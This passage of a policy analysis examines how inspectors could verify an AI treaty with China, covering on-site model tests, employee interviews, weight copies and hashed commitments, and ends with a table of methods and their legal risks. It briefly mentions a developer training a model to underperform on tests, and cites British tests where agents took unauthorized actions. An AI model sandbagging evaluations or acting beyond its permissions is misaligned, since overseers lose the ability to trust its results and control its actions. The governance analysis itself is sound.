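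A test could expose sensitive information from both sides. If inspectors kept the model's full answers, they could use them to train an imitation, so the answers should stay in the room. The questions are a risk for the inspectors' government, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains facts that the government would not want to share. A low score may also be misleading, because the developer could have trained the model to do badly on tests. According to MIRI's summary, evaluators still can't keep up with the capabilities of new models.

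A commercial developer could probably release a model's test score without further detail. But if a ministry ran the test, the result could be a work secret, and a score showing that a model could hack into Chinese power stations might be classified.

### Asking the staff

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, since they need no new technology. But of the verification methods, these may conflict most with Chinese law. Unlike a hash, which has a fixed length, an interview can disclose information that no one predicted. An engineer who told inspectors about an undeclared cluster could face charges of giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, even if the cluster broke the agreement.

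China could promise not to prosecute people who report violations and let inspectors ask employees an agreed list of questions. The promise would work only if employees believed it, and they would be less candid with a Chinese official sitting in on the interview. Secret intelligence gathering, the last of the six layers, will presumably continue with or without an agreement, and an inspection treaty is unlikely to make it legal in China.

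### Handing over copies

Inspectors with a full copy of the weights and the log could already check everything at home on their own machines, but the host could never be sure of getting all the data back. Encrypting the copy would not help much, because someone abroad would still hold the file and could wait until the key leaked. Cankaya's design keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility, even when it is encrypted.

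Verifying a cap on training compute doesn't justify the risk of handing over weights, since weights alone prove little about how much computation produced them. Openly released models carry no such risk. If a developer commits to a hash of its final weights when training ends and publishes the weights months later, anyone can easily hash the published file and check whether it matches.

### What could inspectors use now?

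If an agreement took effect next month, inspectors could rely on satellite images, declared totals, hashed commitments and random checks of serial numbers. They would have a good chance of noticing a large undeclared site or a padded chip list, but a much poorer chance of noticing that a declared site had hidden one training run behind another. Detecting that would require repeating parts of the run in a way both governments trusted.

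American interest in such tools is growing. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, staff at the leading American AI developers asked Washington to support tools for slowing AI development in a way others could verify. Lucid Computing, a startup, now runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes its results, including the failures.

Chinese researchers participate much less in this work. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) reports that the roughly 40 participants at a Berkeley workshop concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. There is some interest in the subject, though. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), a commentary by a scholar at Tsinghua University, opens with British tests in which agents running on American models took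 unauthorized actions. The work at Peking University shows that Chinese cryptographers have the skills, although their paper is about commercial audits.

The shortage of Chinese engineers working on verification could matter as much as any statute. If Americans and Europeans design all the equipment, Chinese regulators will have the same reason to distrust it that they gave for distrusting the H20. Beijing would be more likely to accept a device that Chinese engineers had helped design and tried to break.

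The table assumes a commercial site with no classified work. Its last column is inference.

| Method | What leaves the host's control | What it can prove | What it could leak | Readiness | Chinese category it might still touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Nothing | A large site exists and uses a lot of power | Location and approximate size | In use; may miss sites below 10 megawatts | None from orbit; espionage law on the ground |
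| Chip-sales accounting | Nothing | Roughly how many imported chips a country has | Buyers and suppliers | In use; weak for Chinese-made chips | Supply-chain and espionage rules if someone collects the records in China |
| Declared totals | A few numbers | Nothing unless someone checks them | Chip speed, if hours and chip type are included | Ready | Important data or a state secret once combined nationally |
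| Hashed commitments | 256 bits per file | The host has not changed the file since | Guessable contents, if the host adds no random number | Ready | Probably none |
| Random checks of serial numbers | A few hundred entries, or only a pass mark | Few entries on the list are false | The mix of chip types | Ready; a sealed reader needs development | Important data at critical infrastructure |
| Signed reports from chips | A signed statement | Which software the chip ran | The chip's identity and perhaps its location | Parts exist; not secure enough against governments | Important data; security review of equipment |
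| Traffic interception | Hashes | Declared work explains the traffic | Almost no content; network layout during installation | Pilot under construction | Important data at critical infrastructure |
| Repeating parts of a training run | A yes or no | The training records are genuine | A few bits through deliberate faults | Needs research; pilots under way | Important data, if foreigners control a machine in the room |
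| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof | A statement about a secret file is true | The model's architecture | Fast for sums; experimental for large models; impractical for whole training runs | Possibly export-controlled technology |
| Tests on the premises | A score | How the model performs on the chosen questions | Questions to the host; answers to the inspectors, if they leave the room | Simple versions soon | A work secret, if a ministry runs the test |
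| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whatever people say | Sometimes a violation that devices would miss | Anything an employee knows | Ready technically | Any, including "intelligence" |
| Copies of weights or full logs | Everything in the files | Whatever inspectors can check at home | The model or its recipe | Ready | Export-controlled technology and important data |
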